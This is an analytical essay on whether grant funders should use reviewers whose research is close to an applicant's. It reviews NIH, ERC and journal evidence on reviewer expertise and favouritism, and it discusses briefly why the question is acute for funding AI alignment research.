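# Reviewers Close to an Applicant's Work: What They Know, Whom They Favour, and What Excluding Them Costs AI Alignment

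## What makes a reviewer close, and why closeness helps and harms

Most research funders use peer review, in which other researchers read, criticise and score each proposal. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite an estimate that peer review guides more than 95% of academic medical research funding. The funder must choose the reviewers, and the researchers best able to understand a proposal tend to do similar work. A reviewer is close if their own research is near the proposal in topic, method or agenda, and distant if it is not.

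Suppose a funder receives a proposal to study how a common pesticide damages nerve cells. A cardiologist reviewing it would have no stake in the result, but little idea whether the experiments would work. A neurotoxicologist, who studies poisons of the nervous system, would know, and might also know that another laboratory tried the same thing years ago and gave up. But the grant would also support her field, which she chose because she thinks it matters. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, quotes a reviewer who admitted to thinking while on a panel that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." Closeness can also bias reviewers against a proposal. As Li notes, they may want it to fail if the applicant runs a competing laboratory.

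### How a proposal gets its score

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in the review system of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its study sections are standing committees of scientists, each covering a theme such as cell signalling. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the current steps. At least three committee members write critiques of an application and give it preliminary scores from 1 to 9. The whole committee then usually discusses only the applications in the better half by preliminary score. Every member without a conflict of interest then enters a final score, and NIH averages these scores. Staff at the institute that would pay for the work weigh the score and the critiques against the institute's priorities and propose a funding plan, and the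 institute's leadership decides.

That last step used to be nearly automatic. When Li wrote, institutes funded applications in order of score until the money ran out, departing from that order in fewer than 4% of cases. NIH (2025) now treats peer review as one factor among several, alongside health priorities, the research workforce and available funds. In August 2026 the agency also proposed to stop releasing scores. Under NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026), applicants and institute staff would see only whether an application was "Most Competitive" (the top quarter), "Competitive" (the next quarter) or "Not Discussed". Reviewers' scores would still determine the category, so a generous or harsh reviewer could still move an application from one category to another.

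According to Li, the officers who run study sections choose the first readers of an application for intellectual fit, so their closeness to the work is deliberate. Those readers speak first in the discussion, and theirs may be the only detailed reading of applications that the committee never discusses. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* increases the share of undiscussed applications by cutting the share discussed to 30–35% in most meetings for the October 2026 funding round. The cut is meant to deal with meetings that the committees missed during the 2025 lapse in government funding.

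By contrast, the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across all fields, uses small panels that each cover a broad range of research (ERC, 2025). It tells panel members that each of them represents an important area of research and that the panel decides as a whole (ERC, 2025). A proposal may well have only one panel member who is close to the work, and the others would then rely on what that person says.

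### Four kinds of closeness

People say that a reviewer is "close to the work" and mean quite different things by it.

A reviewer is most obviously close to an applicant's work when she studies the same topic, such as the same pesticide. She can judge whether the question is open and whether the answer would matter. A reviewer who shares only a method, such as one who uses the same imaging technique on stroke patients, can say whether the measurements will be clean but has no special insight into whether the pesticide research matters.

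A reviewer may also belong to the applicant's camp, a group of researchers who share a view of what the main problem is and which research would solve it. Researchers who study the same topic can belong to different camps. Two neurotoxicologists might study the same poison for twenty years, one convinced that the damage starts in the cell's energy supply and the other that it starts in the immune system. Each understands the other's proposals very well but may think they are a waste of money.

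Topic, method and camp are all forms of intellectual closeness, meaning closeness in the content of the research. Analysts measure it with citations, shared keywords or text similarity. Li counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. This measure is practical because publication databases record citations, but it is imprecise. Scientists cite allies, rivals and the inventors of standard techniques, so a citation shows that the reviewer knows the work but not whether she likes it.

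A social tie is a personal or institutional link, such as co-authorship, a shared employer, supervision or friendship. It often comes with intellectual closeness, because people write papers with those who share their interests, but either can exist without the other. A historian may share an employer with a neurotoxicologist and know nothing about her research, while a stranger on another continent may be running nearly the same experiment as she is.

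Guthrie and colleagues, who examined 105 papers on grant review, distinguish cronyism, meaning favour for people one is connected to, from "cognitive particularism", roughly favour for one's own school of thought. They judged the criticism of cronyism valid and found that well-conducted studies supported it, but they found conflicting evidence on cognitive particularism. Evidence that reviewers favour their friends therefore doesn't establish that they also favour work on their own topic.

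### What conflict-of-interest rules cover

A conflict-of-interest rule bars a reviewer from judging an application because of a defined tie to the applicant. At NIH, the reviewer usually stays on the committee but has to leave the room for that application and is not allowed to read, discuss or score it. NIH lists the ties that count, as do the European Commission's *Expert Code of Conduct* (2024) for the ERC, the *Guidelines for Avoiding Conflicts of Interest* (2010) of the German Research Foundation (DFG), and *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest* of the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

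| Reviewer's link to the applicant | NIH | ERC | German Research Foundation (2010) | US National Science Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same employer | Conflict | Conflict, with rare exceptions | Conflict in the same department; case by case in the same university | Conflict if the employer has a financial interest in the outcome |
| Collaborator | Conflict for 3 years | Conflict for 5 years | Conflict if close cooperation is current or planned; case by case for 3 years | Possible conflict, no time limit given |
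| Adviser or trainee | Conflict for 10 years | Conflict, no time limit | Conflict until 6 years after the relationship ends | Possible conflict for a PhD adviser or student |
| Same research topic | Generally no conflict | Not listed, though scientific rivalry with the applicant is a conflict | Case by case if the reviewer has a competing project | Not listed |

The top three rows are mostly social ties, which the funders treat fairly strictly. These ties are practical to check because, for example, a co-authored paper has a date that an administrator can look up. The bottom row is mostly empty. NIH lists "Working in the same scientific area" and membership of the same research network among the things that are generally not a conflict. Citing the applicant's papers is not listed among the conflicts. So a neurotoxicologist who has cited the applicant in every paper since her doctorate stays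 and votes, while one who wrote a paper with him two years ago has to leave the room.

When funders do act on the content of research, they are guarding against hostile reviewers at least as much as friendly ones. The ERC excludes anyone with a history of "scientific rivalry or professional hostility" towards the applicant, and the German Research Foundation considers case by case reviewers who are preparing or running a project on a closely related topic, which it labels "competition". No funder in the table has a rule against a reviewer who simply believes in the applicant's approach, though general clauses might cover one. The European Commission may exclude experts in any situation that casts doubt on their impartiality. NIH asks reviewers who doubt their own objectivity to speak to the officer in charge, but a reviewer who believes in the approach seldom has such doubts.

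Funders also make exceptions for reviewers with conflicts of interest, because a review by someone who doesn't know the field can be worse than one by someone with a stake in the outcome. NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012) lets a senior official allow a reviewer with a conflict to take part if there is no other practical way to get competent expert advice and the conflict is not too serious. The European Commission makes a similar exception for an expert from another department of the applicant's institution when few people are qualified.

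### Accuracy and bias in five proposals

Accuracy is how strongly a reviewer's judgment tracks the quality of the proposal. Bias is a shift in that judgment caused by closeness rather than quality, either upward (favour) or downward (harshness). A reviewer can be both quite accurate and quite biased, so knowing whether she is biased is not enough to decide whether to use her.

Suppose a funder has five proposals, A to E, and money for two. Each has a true quality out of ten, which the funder can't see when choosing. The distant reviewer has no bias, but her scores are off by one to three points in either direction. The close reviewer judges quality exactly, then adds one point to the proposals in her own area, C and E.

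| Proposal | True quality | Distant reviewer's score | Close reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| C (close reviewer's area) | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E (close reviewer's area) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The distant reviewer's errors add up to zero, so she is fair on average, but she funds C and A and leaves B without funding. The close reviewer is unfair to three of the five applicants, but she still ranks all five correctly because the proposals are two points apart and her extra point is too small to change their order.

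If C's quality were 7.5 instead of 6, the close reviewer would give it 8.5, it would overtake B, and the funder would choose a proposal half a point worse. A reviewer who reads quality exactly and adds one point to her own area can only promote a proposal over one that is less than a point better. A bias of three points mostly removes that protection. C, at its original 6, would then score 9 and beat B, which is the same error the distant reviewer made. Harshness can cause this error too. If B were in the close reviewer's area and she took three points off it, C would win by 6 to 5. Bias does harm when proposals from different areas compete for the same money. If all five proposals were in her area, her bias would move every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

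The table makes the close reviewer look too good because it assumes she reads every proposal exactly, which nobody does. A neurotoxicologist is herself a distant reviewer when the proposal is about kidneys. If she gives A, B and D the distant reviewer's scores and keeps her own for C and E, B and C tie at 7. Without the extra point her bias adds to C, B would be ahead. She still does better than the distant reviewer, but her bias can now make the funder's choice worse.

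Guthrie and colleagues report studies in which agreement between single reviewers of the same proposal was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement, though two other studies found much more agreement. Low agreement could mean that reviewers are guessing, or that they are well informed but have different tastes, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. Li tries to tell them apart by taking quality into account, using nearly 100,000 NIH applications. If close reviewers know more, strong applicants should gain from having one and weak applicants should lose, whereas if close reviewers are biased, their applicants should all gain or all lose, regardless of quality.

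The number of reviewers also matters. Averaging scores reduces independent errors, so a typical error of two points falls to about 1.2 with three distant reviewers and 0.6 with ten. It does not reduce a bias the reviewers share. If ten reviewers each add a point to proposals in their common area, the average will be a point too high, and their agreement will make it look reliable. One such reviewer among four raises the average by only a quarter of a point. Guthrie and colleagues describe a study in which experts from one discipline agreed with each other considerably more than experts from different disciplines did, and they warn that several members from one discipline could skew a panel's decisions.

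A close reviewer's bias also affects the same applicants year after year, while a distant reviewer's mistakes fall on different ones, and applicants who are repeatedly affected may notice. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li points out that a researcher who expects a hostile committee may put less effort into both the research and the application. Comparing scores within a single round would not detect this.

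### Why the question is acute in AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Its researchers disagree about what the hard part is. Some think nobody can trust a system without seeing what it is computing, so they build tools to read its internal workings. Others worry about how people will supervise systems more capable than themselves, and test methods of oversight on today's models. A third camp believes that the field lacks a basic theory of goal-directed systems, and that much work on current models misses the point. Because the camps disagree about the problem, they also disagree about which proposals are good. A person who can follow a technical proposal in one camp has often learned how by working in it, and a rule about co-authors and employers would not cover that allegiance. A funder of alignment research may have few competent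 reviewers to call who have no stake in the dispute, whereas biomedical funders can at least hope to find one.

People hold three views about how funders should treat close reviewers, in alignment or any other field. One is that funders should use them, because the benefit of their knowledge outweighs the harm of their favouritism. Another is that funders should exclude them from proposals near their own work, because their favouritism takes money from better projects elsewhere. The third is that funders should expect them to be too harsh, because they see every flaw in work like their own and may be competing with the people who do it.

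## The case for using close reviewers: the NIH study

The main evidence for using close reviewers comes from the economist Danielle Li's NIH study. She designed it to weigh their knowledge against their favouritism, which as far as she knew nobody had done before. Her May 2013 draft gives the model, methods and results at length. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), states the conclusion more cautiously.

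### When a committee should listen to a biased reviewer

Li models a committee deciding whether to fund one proposal. The committee could instead spend the money on something worth more than the average proposal, so without advice it would reject every proposal. One reviewer reads the proposal and forms an impression of its quality, which is more accurate if the work is close to her own. She then recommends funding or rejection. She can make either recommendation without penalty, and the committee can't check it.

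The reviewer wants what the committee wants if the proposal is far from her own work. If it is close, she also gets a personal benefit, B, when the committee funds it, regardless of its quality. For example, its results might be useful to her laboratory. So she recommends any close proposal that she thinks is worth more than the committee's alternative minus B.

Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the alternative is worth 7, and a neurotoxicologist can judge the quality of pesticide proposals exactly. If she has no bias, she recommends the 8s, 9s and 10s, and the committee funds them. If her bias, B, is 2, she recommends everything above 5. The committee then funds some 6s, which are worse than its alternative, but the proposals she recommends still average 8, so following her is better than ignoring her. If B is 5, she recommends everything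 above 2. Those proposals average only 6.5, so a committee that understands her motives will ignore her and fund no pesticide proposals, including the 10s.

In this example the committee ignores the reviewer once B exceeds 4. Li proves that such a threshold exists in her model, even when the committee has to guess whether the reviewer is close to the proposal.

Above the threshold, advice is worse than no advice, but a committee that can choose its reviewers should switch to a distant one before B gets that high. A distant reviewer who could tell only whether a proposal was in the better half would recommend the 6s to 10s, as the neurotoxicologist does when B is 2. If B were 3, the committee would still listen to the neurotoxicologist if it had no one else, but it would do better with the distant reviewer.

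### Telling favour from knowledge

Nobody can observe B or how clearly a reviewer sees quality, so Li has to infer both from funding decisions. Comparing how often close and distant applicants win grants isn't enough to infer them.

Li shows that equally good applicants can have different chances of funding even when reviewers are unbiased. Critics of NIH had often assumed that such differences must come from bias. Suppose nobody on a committee understands pesticide research. The committee funds none of it, because the average proposal is worse than the alternative. If an unbiased neurotoxicologist then joins, the committee will fund the proposals she vouches for, and pesticide researchers will win more grants than before.

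To separate the two effects, Li assumes that a reviewer's reading of quality is off by a random amount, equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and +a. A close reviewer has a smaller a. If Q is the proposal's true quality and U is the value of the committee's alternative, then, in a slightly simplified version of Li's formula:

chance of funding = 1/2 + (Q − U + B) / 2a

A larger B raises the level of funding by adding the same amount to the chance of every close proposal, good or bad. A smaller a makes the slope steeper, because each extra point of quality adds 1/(2a) to the chance of funding. The table gives the chances when the alternative is worth 7 and any bias is one point. The value of a is 4 for a reviewer with a blurred view of quality and 2 for one with a clear view.

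| True quality | Blurred view, no bias | Blurred view, biased | Clear view, no bias | Clear view, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 37.5% | 0% | 25% |
| 6 | 37.5% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 50% | 62.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

An unbiased reviewer with a clear view helps the strong proposal and badly hurts the weak one, while a biased reviewer with a blurred view helps all four proposals equally. The last column shows a reviewer with both a clear view and a bias. At quality 8, a third of the advantage in that column comes from the clearer view, but we can see this only by comparing proposals of different quality. The column looks like plain favouritism because no proposal does worse than it would with an unbiased reviewer whose view is blurred, and most do much better.

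The same one point of bias adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of funding when the reviewer's view is blurred and 25 when it is clear. The change in level therefore measures how much bias affects funding, not the size of B. The formula works only for proposals near the funding line, since a chance can't go below zero or above 100%.

Li runs this test with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, in this case whether an application's score cleared the funding line. The factors include the number of influential close reviewers, the application's quality, and that quality multiplied by whether the applicant had any influential close reviewer. Li reads the first factor's contribution (the level effect) as bias and the multiplied term's contribution (the extra slope) as expertise. She also accounts for how competitive each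 committee was, because a very high funding line can make funding look less responsive to quality.

### Measuring the quality of rejected work

Li's data cover 93,558 applications for R01 grants from 36,785 scientists between 1992 and 2005. The R01 is NIH's standard grant for a single research project, and at the time of Li's paper it paid an average of $1.7 million over three to five years. Attendance lists gave her the names of everyone at more than 2,000 meetings of 250 study sections, the committees that review applications. Of all the R01 applications that study sections reviewed, she could match about half to one of these lists.

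NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, so Li never saw how a close reviewer voted. She instead measured how the whole committee treated an applicant when a close reviewer had more influence.

The test needs a measure of quality for rejected applications as well as successful ones. Li could construct one because NIH expects R01 applicants to show preliminary results so advanced that much of the work is nearly finished. Applicants often publish this work whether or not they get the grant. Li looked for papers by each applicant that matched the title of the proposal. For example, one application from 2001 was titled "Traumatic Brain Injury and Marrow Stromal Cells". Within a year the same scientist published a paper on treating brain injury in rats with bone marrow stromal cells, so Li counted that paper towards the application. She measured each application's quality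 by the number of citations to its matching papers. This measure is open to dispute, but it treats funded and rejected work alike.

She counted only papers published within a year of the review, because the grant could hardly have paid for them. Money usually arrived four to six months after the review, and a journal then took from three months to more than a year to publish a paper. Without this limit, the count could have included extra papers that a favoured applicant produced with the grant, which would have made the favour look deserved.

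Li used differences between NIH's institutes to check whether grants were still affecting her measure. Two applications could get the same score at the same meeting but go to different institutes, only one of which could afford to fund the application it received. If the money were producing extra citations, the funded applications would have had more of them, but they did not once Li took scores into account.

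### Comparing permanent and temporary members

Closeness was harder to separate from quality. Li counts reviewers as close if they have cited the applicant, but reviewers cite good scientists more than mediocre ones, so an applicant with many close reviewers is probably a better applicant. If such applicants win more grants, we can't tell whether the close reviewers are the reason.

Li's solution relies on how NIH staffs its committees. The average meeting had about 17 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and about 12 temporary members, whom officers called in as needed. She compares applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. Suppose two reviewers have cited Anna's work and two have cited Ben's. Both of Anna's are permanent, while one of Ben's is temporary, so Anna's close reviewers have more influence.

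Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones mainly because they do more of the work. A permanent member was typically one of the first readers for eight to ten applications, while a temporary member was a first reader for only one or two. Permanent members also had to attend every discussion, while temporary members often missed votes on applications they had not read. Li checked this with 4,909 reviewers who served in both roles at different times. Among applicants whose work was close to a reviewer's, the share who won funding was 0.3 percentage points higher when she was permanent than when she was temporary, a small but statistically significant difference.

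The comparison would mislead if permanent members tended to cite better scientists. Li suggests this could happen because an officer may call in a temporary reviewer when no permanent member knows an applicant's work, and such applicants may be weaker scientists. She found little sign of it. Applicants with one close permanent member and applicants with one close temporary member had the same median record, 15 papers in the previous five years, and the quality of their applications was almost identical. Applicants with two close reviewers, both temporary, had fewer papers than the others, but by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread).

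### How much favour and how much knowledge

In the 2013 draft, applicants at the same meeting had a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding for each additional close permanent member, compared with an average chance of 21.4%. When Li compared applicants with similar publication and grant records, the advantage fell to 1.5 points. When she also held the total number of close reviewers constant, it fell to 0.7 points, or 3.1% of the average chance. Li thinks most of the original gap reflected the quality of the applicants. But some of it may have come from the influence of close temporary members, which holding the total constant also removes.

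About 0.5 of the 0.7 points, or 2.3% of the average chance, is bias, meaning that the applicant gets it regardless of quality. In her conclusion, Li attributes the full 3.1% to bias, but her breakdown supports only 2.3%. The rest can come from expertise, since a committee that trusts its information about a proposal is more willing to fund it.

Li judges the size of the bias by comparing it with the effect of quality, measured in citations. For an applicant with no close permanent member, 100 more citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 percentage points, so one standard deviation of quality (302 citations) raised it by 2.0 points. Through bias alone, having one more close permanent member had the same effect as about a quarter of a standard deviation of quality, or 73 citations. The median application's papers received only 36. The bias is equivalent to so many citations partly because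 committees responded so little to quality as Li measures it.

When an applicant had a close permanent member, 100 more citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 percentage points, compared with 0.67 otherwise, a 63% larger effect. In one passage Li describes these figures as the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in citations, but the effects of such an increase are 3.3 and 2.0 points. The mistake doesn't affect her main claim that funding followed quality over 50% more closely when the applicant had a close permanent member.

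This also suggests that NIH committees were below the threshold in Li's model. If they had considered close reviewers too biased to listen to, funding would have followed quality less closely for these applicants, but it followed quality more closely.

Li adds that having a close reviewer may hurt weak applicants, as the model predicts when the reviewer has little bias. Her main estimates do not clearly show this. If quality is measured by citation count, an application with no citations still gained the half point from bias, and each citation increased the advantage. On that reading, close reviewers helped committees identify strong proposals, but their favouritism kept their knowledge from hurting weak ones.

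Li repeated the test in several ways. One version measures quality with papers from the year of the review and the year before, to further reduce any effect of the grant money. Another drops the comparison between permanent and temporary members and follows the same scientists from meeting to meeting as the number of close reviewers they have, permanent or temporary, changes.

| Version of the test | Bias per close reviewer (percentage points) | Effect of 100 citations without a close reviewer (percentage points) | Effect of 100 citations with a close reviewer (percentage points) |
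|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (permanent members) | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Earlier papers (permanent members) | 0.54 | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| Same scientist at different meetings (all members) | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

Bias and expertise appear in all three versions, though with earlier papers the extra response to quality is 44%, a little under the "over 50 percent" that Li reports. In the last row, quality made almost no difference to a scientist's chances unless at least one reviewer had cited her. But the evidence for extra expertise is weakest in that row, and chance could plausibly explain the result. In another version, Li let the effect of quality follow a curve instead of a straight line, and the estimate of bias fell to 0.36 points, which is also only on the edge of statistical significance.

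The biggest weakness in the case for expertise is that its benefit shows up clearly only in whether an application cleared the funding line. When Li looked at the scores themselves, each additional close permanent member raised an application's score by about a fifth of a percentile through bias, but scores did not follow quality significantly more closely. Close reviewers also did not make committees better at deciding which applications to discuss. Li suggests that reviewers pay most attention to applications near the funding line, where their opinion can decide the outcome. That may be right, but people who understand proposals better should also be better at ranking them, and the scores give only weak support for this. This weakness matters more now that NIH institutes no longer fund almost strictly in order of score.

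One could also object that what Li calls bias is knowledge. Perhaps neurotoxicologists support pesticide proposals with few citations because they see value in them that other scientists miss. Li answers that funding would then follow citations less closely in the reviewers' own areas, but it follows them more closely. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a reviewer could be good at predicting which work other scientists will cite and also recognise some good work that others won't cite.

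The half point is also an average across admirers and competitors, since citations don't show which a reviewer is. If some close reviewers were hostile, the friendly ones must have been more generous than the average.

### What NIH would have funded without the close reviewers' influence

Since close reviewers brought both bias and expertise, Li calculated what would happen if committees lost both. She subtracted the estimated effects of close permanent members from each application's chance of funding. She then re-ranked the applications at each meeting and assumed the same number would be funded as before.

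In the 2013 draft, 2,500 applications, or 2.7% of the total, change status. Because the number of grants stays the same, half of these lose funding and half gain it. The number of funded applicants with close reviewers falls by 4.5%, so these applicants had benefited as a group. But the new set of grants produces 2.3% fewer citations, 3.3% fewer papers and 2.5% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%.

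These losses look small because most grants would go to the same applicants either way. When a grant does go to a different applicant, the replacement brings about 126 fewer citations on average, while the average grant brought 277. NIH spent more than $34 billion on the grants in Li's sample. If the purpose of that money was to produce citations, losing 2.3% of them is equivalent to wasting about $800 million over fourteen years.

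A funder could probably gain more by improving its worst committees. At the median committee, a one-standard-deviation increase in an application's quality raised its chance of funding by 6.3%. At a committee better than three-quarters of the others, it raised the chance by 13.3%. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. Without the effects of closeness, the median committee's figure falls to 4.7%, a much smaller difference than that between good and bad committees. Li suggests that some of the bad committees may have had other aims, such as supporting new investigators.

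The 2017 article keeps the main result but words it more carefully. Li wrote in the draft that the gains from expertise "tend to dominate" the losses from bias, but the published abstract says that they "weakly dominate" them. Economists usually use "weakly" to mean "at least as large as", so the gains and losses could be equal. The abstract gives no figures, but the American Economic Association, in *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), reports a loss of around 3%, which is close to the draft's range. It also describes the same steeper slope between quality and funding for applicants with close reviewers. The case for using close reviewers is therefore that they do not make funding decisions worse overall and probably make them slightly better.

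Ideally, a funder would keep the reviewers' knowledge and remove their bias. But as Li told the American Economic Association, it is much harder to say "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest". Her calculation removes both the knowledge and the bias, so it doesn't show how much a funder would gain by removing the bias alone.

### Why the result does not settle what exclusion would do

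Li's 3% figure comes from a simulation in which the committee's membership stays the same, but the committee treats applicants with close permanent members as if those members were distant. Close temporary members keep any influence they had. The American Economic Association's description of the 3% as the loss if NIH excluded closely linked researchers is therefore slightly inaccurate.

Actually excluding close reviewers would be more disruptive, because about 60% of the applications in Li's sample had at least one at the meeting, and officers would need to find new readers for many of them. If the new readers knew little about the subject, the loss could be much larger than 3%. If they knew the subject well but had not cited the applicant, the loss could be smaller, but they might be just as biased as the reviewers they replaced.

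The cost would also depend on how the rule worked. The average permanent member had cited about four of the 54 or so applicants at a meeting. NIH could make her leave the room for those four and still have her opinion on the other 50 or so, but if it removed her from the committee, it would lose her opinion on all of them. Li's calculation does not distinguish between these rules, because it changes only how committees treat applicants, not who sits on them.

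NIH's conflict-of-interest rules had also removed most reviewers with social ties to the applicant before Li measured bias. The half point is the bias that remained among the reviewers whom NIH allowed to vote. We can infer little from it about how much an applicant's co-authors would have favoured him if they had stayed in the room.

Li's results therefore support keeping reviewers who are close to the applicant only in their research, but not those who also have social ties. A funder should not assume that its reviewers are as mildly biased as those in Li's data if its rules on social ties are looser than the NIH's, or if its field is so small that most of the people who understand a proposal have worked with its author.

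## The case for excluding close reviewers: favour and its costs

Li found that close reviewers at NIH favoured work near their own and that their knowledge roughly made up for it. People who want to exclude close reviewers can accept both findings, because knowledge and favour offset each other only overall and affect different people. A kidney researcher who loses a grant to a weaker pesticide project gains nothing when the neurotoxicologist on the panel judges other pesticide projects well. Li told Kellogg Insight that reviewers' preference for their own area does lead to less qualified people winning funding ahead of more deserving people in other fields.

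They can also object that her total leaves out any researcher who expected an unfair hearing and never applied, since she could count only the applications that NIH received.

The argument needs evidence that favour exists and isn't just a reward for better work. Li used citations to tell the two apart. Another way is to compare two reviewers of the same proposal, because its quality is the same for both and doesn't have to be measured.

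### Two reviewers, one proposal

Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, examined all 37,073 applications for ERC grants from 2019 to 2023 for homophily, a preference for people like oneself. They looked at whether reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who shared their gender, citizenship or country of work.

The ERC's procedure suits the comparison well. In the first step, about four panel members read a short version of each proposal and score it on their own, from 1 to 5 in half points, with one score for the project and another for the applicant. The panel then meets and sends about a third of the proposals on to a second step, which adds a longer proposal, reports from outside referees and an interview. Since several members score each proposal and each member scores many proposals, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub could split every score into four parts:

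score = level of the proposal + leniency of the reviewer + δ (only if the two share the trait) + chance

Suppose a Frenchwoman at a laboratory in Lyon applies. A French panel member who works in France scores her project 4, and a Swedish member who works in Sweden scores it 3.5. The French member may be generous to everyone. If he usually scores 0.3 points higher than the Swede, his leniency explains 0.3 of the gap and leaves 0.2 unexplained. δ is in effect the average of these remainders over about 154,000 first-step scores.

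| What reviewer and applicant share | Gain in first-step project score (δ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.024 | 0.013 to 0.035 |
| Country of work but not citizenship | 0.056 | 0.027 to 0.086 |
| Citizenship but not country of work | 0.075 | 0.048 to 0.101 |
| Both country of work and citizenship | 0.164 | 0.135 to 0.193 |

The gain of 0.164 points is 16% of a standard deviation. Scores come in half points, so a gain of this size would result if one in three of these reviewers added half a point and the rest added nothing. The applicant's score rose by only half as much (0.083), although one might expect a compatriot to favour the person more than the project. Reviewers did not favour applicants from institutions of similar standing to their own.

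*Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process* reports that panel members at the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council also tended to favour applicants with characteristics like their own, or to penalise them less.

### Could taste or knowledge explain it?

A French reviewer might score a French proposal highly because he likes its content rather than its nationality, since researchers in one country may share a taste for certain topics and methods. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub tested this explanation by adding measures of closeness to the calculation, one at a time.

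They measured text similarity with SPECTER2, a language model that turns scientific texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts about similar things. They compared each proposal's title and abstract with those of the reviewer's 20 most-cited papers since 2000. For co-authorship, they checked whether the reviewer and applicant had written a paper together, or with the same third person, in the previous ten years. For topic, they checked whether the applicant had chosen the keyword most common among the proposals the reviewer scored that year. The effect of sharing a country and citizenship stayed the same each time.

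The other respectable reason is that the French reviewer may know the laboratory in Lyon and what it can do. But as in Li's test, such knowledge should lower the scores of weak proposals as well as raise those of strong ones, so a better-informed reviewer should give more scores at both ends of the scale.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub looked at how often reviewers gave each possible score. Reviewers who shared both country and citizenship with the applicant were 1.0 percentage point more likely to give the project a 5, a large increase given that only 4.7% of scores are 5s. They were 0.6 percentage points less likely to give it a 1. Across both steps of the procedure, the extra scores were concentrated at the top, with little sign of extra scores at the bottom, a pattern that better information alone would not produce.

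The test can't rule out that compatriots are both better informed and generous, since generosity would lift weak proposals back out of the bottom scores, as it does in Li's model. The test also assumes that reviewers who know little give middling scores. If they instead mark down whatever they can't assess, knowledge would raise scores without any favour. For example, the Swedish reviewer may doubt that an unfamiliar laboratory can do the work, while the French reviewer knows that it can.

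A bigger problem for the case against close reviewers is that shared nationality doesn't imply intellectual closeness. A French neurotoxicologist and a French historian have the same nationality but no research in common. We can't infer from the figure of 0.164 how much a neurotoxicologist favours neurotoxicology, particularly as the figure stays the same after adjusting for closeness in content. The main article gives no figure for the effect of text similarity, and we can't work it out from the unchanged result, which could be because similarity hardly affects scores or because compatriots' research is hardly more similar than anyone else's.

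The ERC study provides evidence that eminent scientists favour people like themselves even when they score alone, under strict rules on social ties, and have little obvious to gain. A reviewer whose own field stands to benefit has more reason to do so, but this is an inference, and the study did not measure it.

Excluding compatriots would also lose much less expertise than excluding intellectually close reviewers. A funder that replaces a French neurotoxicologist with a German one probably loses little knowledge of pesticides, but it would lose most of that knowledge if it had to replace her with a cardiologist. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub suggest that funders could limit matches of country and citizenship where practical, and note that the World Trade Organization keeps people from the countries in a dispute off the panel that hears it.

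### From scores to grants

If one of four scores rises by 0.164 points, the average rises by 0.04, which matters only for proposals very close to the cutoff. But ERC panels do more than average the scores. About 15 members discuss the proposals, and a member who likes one can argue for it.

Each proposal gets only one panel decision per step, so Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub could not compare two verdicts on the same proposal. They could only check whether applicants did better when more panel members matched them. One additional member who shared the applicant's country and citizenship was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of passing the first step. Over both steps, it was associated with a 1.0 point higher chance of a grant, compared with an average chance of 14.2%. This is twice Li's estimate of the bias from a close permanent member at NIH, but it is much less certain.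 A panel that attracts strong French proposals may also have more French members, which would produce the correlation without any favour.

If favour does explain the correlation, it helps some countries more than others. Researchers working in Germany, the UK, France, Italy and Spain submit just over half of all proposals. On average, 4.6% of their panel shares both their country and their citizenship, compared with 1.5% for applicants elsewhere. Counting all three kinds of national match, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub calculate that favour adds 1.7 percentage points to the funding chances of applicants in these five countries and 0.8 to everyone else's. The gap is about 6% of the average chance of a grant. Most of the association appears in the first step, and an applicant who fails there never reaches the outside referees or the interview, which might have corrected the mistake.

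### Favour in judging finished work

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the work will turn out, and a reviewer who knows the applicant may have private information that improves the guess. A finished manuscript should contain everything a reviewer needs, so if reviewers of manuscripts still favour people close to them, private information is a less likely explanation.

*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examines 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal tells reviewers to ignore novelty and importance and judge only whether the science is valid. The researchers scored each recommendation from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept", and measured closeness by counting steps in the network of co-authors. A reviewer who had ever written a paper with one of the manuscript's authors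 was one step away, and a reviewer who had written with an author's co-author was two steps away. They grouped everyone further out at three or more.

Across all manuscripts, each step closer was associated with a first-round score 0.195 points higher. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, the difference was 0.088 points, so about half of the original difference came from which manuscripts went to which reviewers. The within-manuscript difference rose to 0.107 after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' prominence. The drop from 0.195 is a reason to be wary of studies that can't compare reviewers of the same work.

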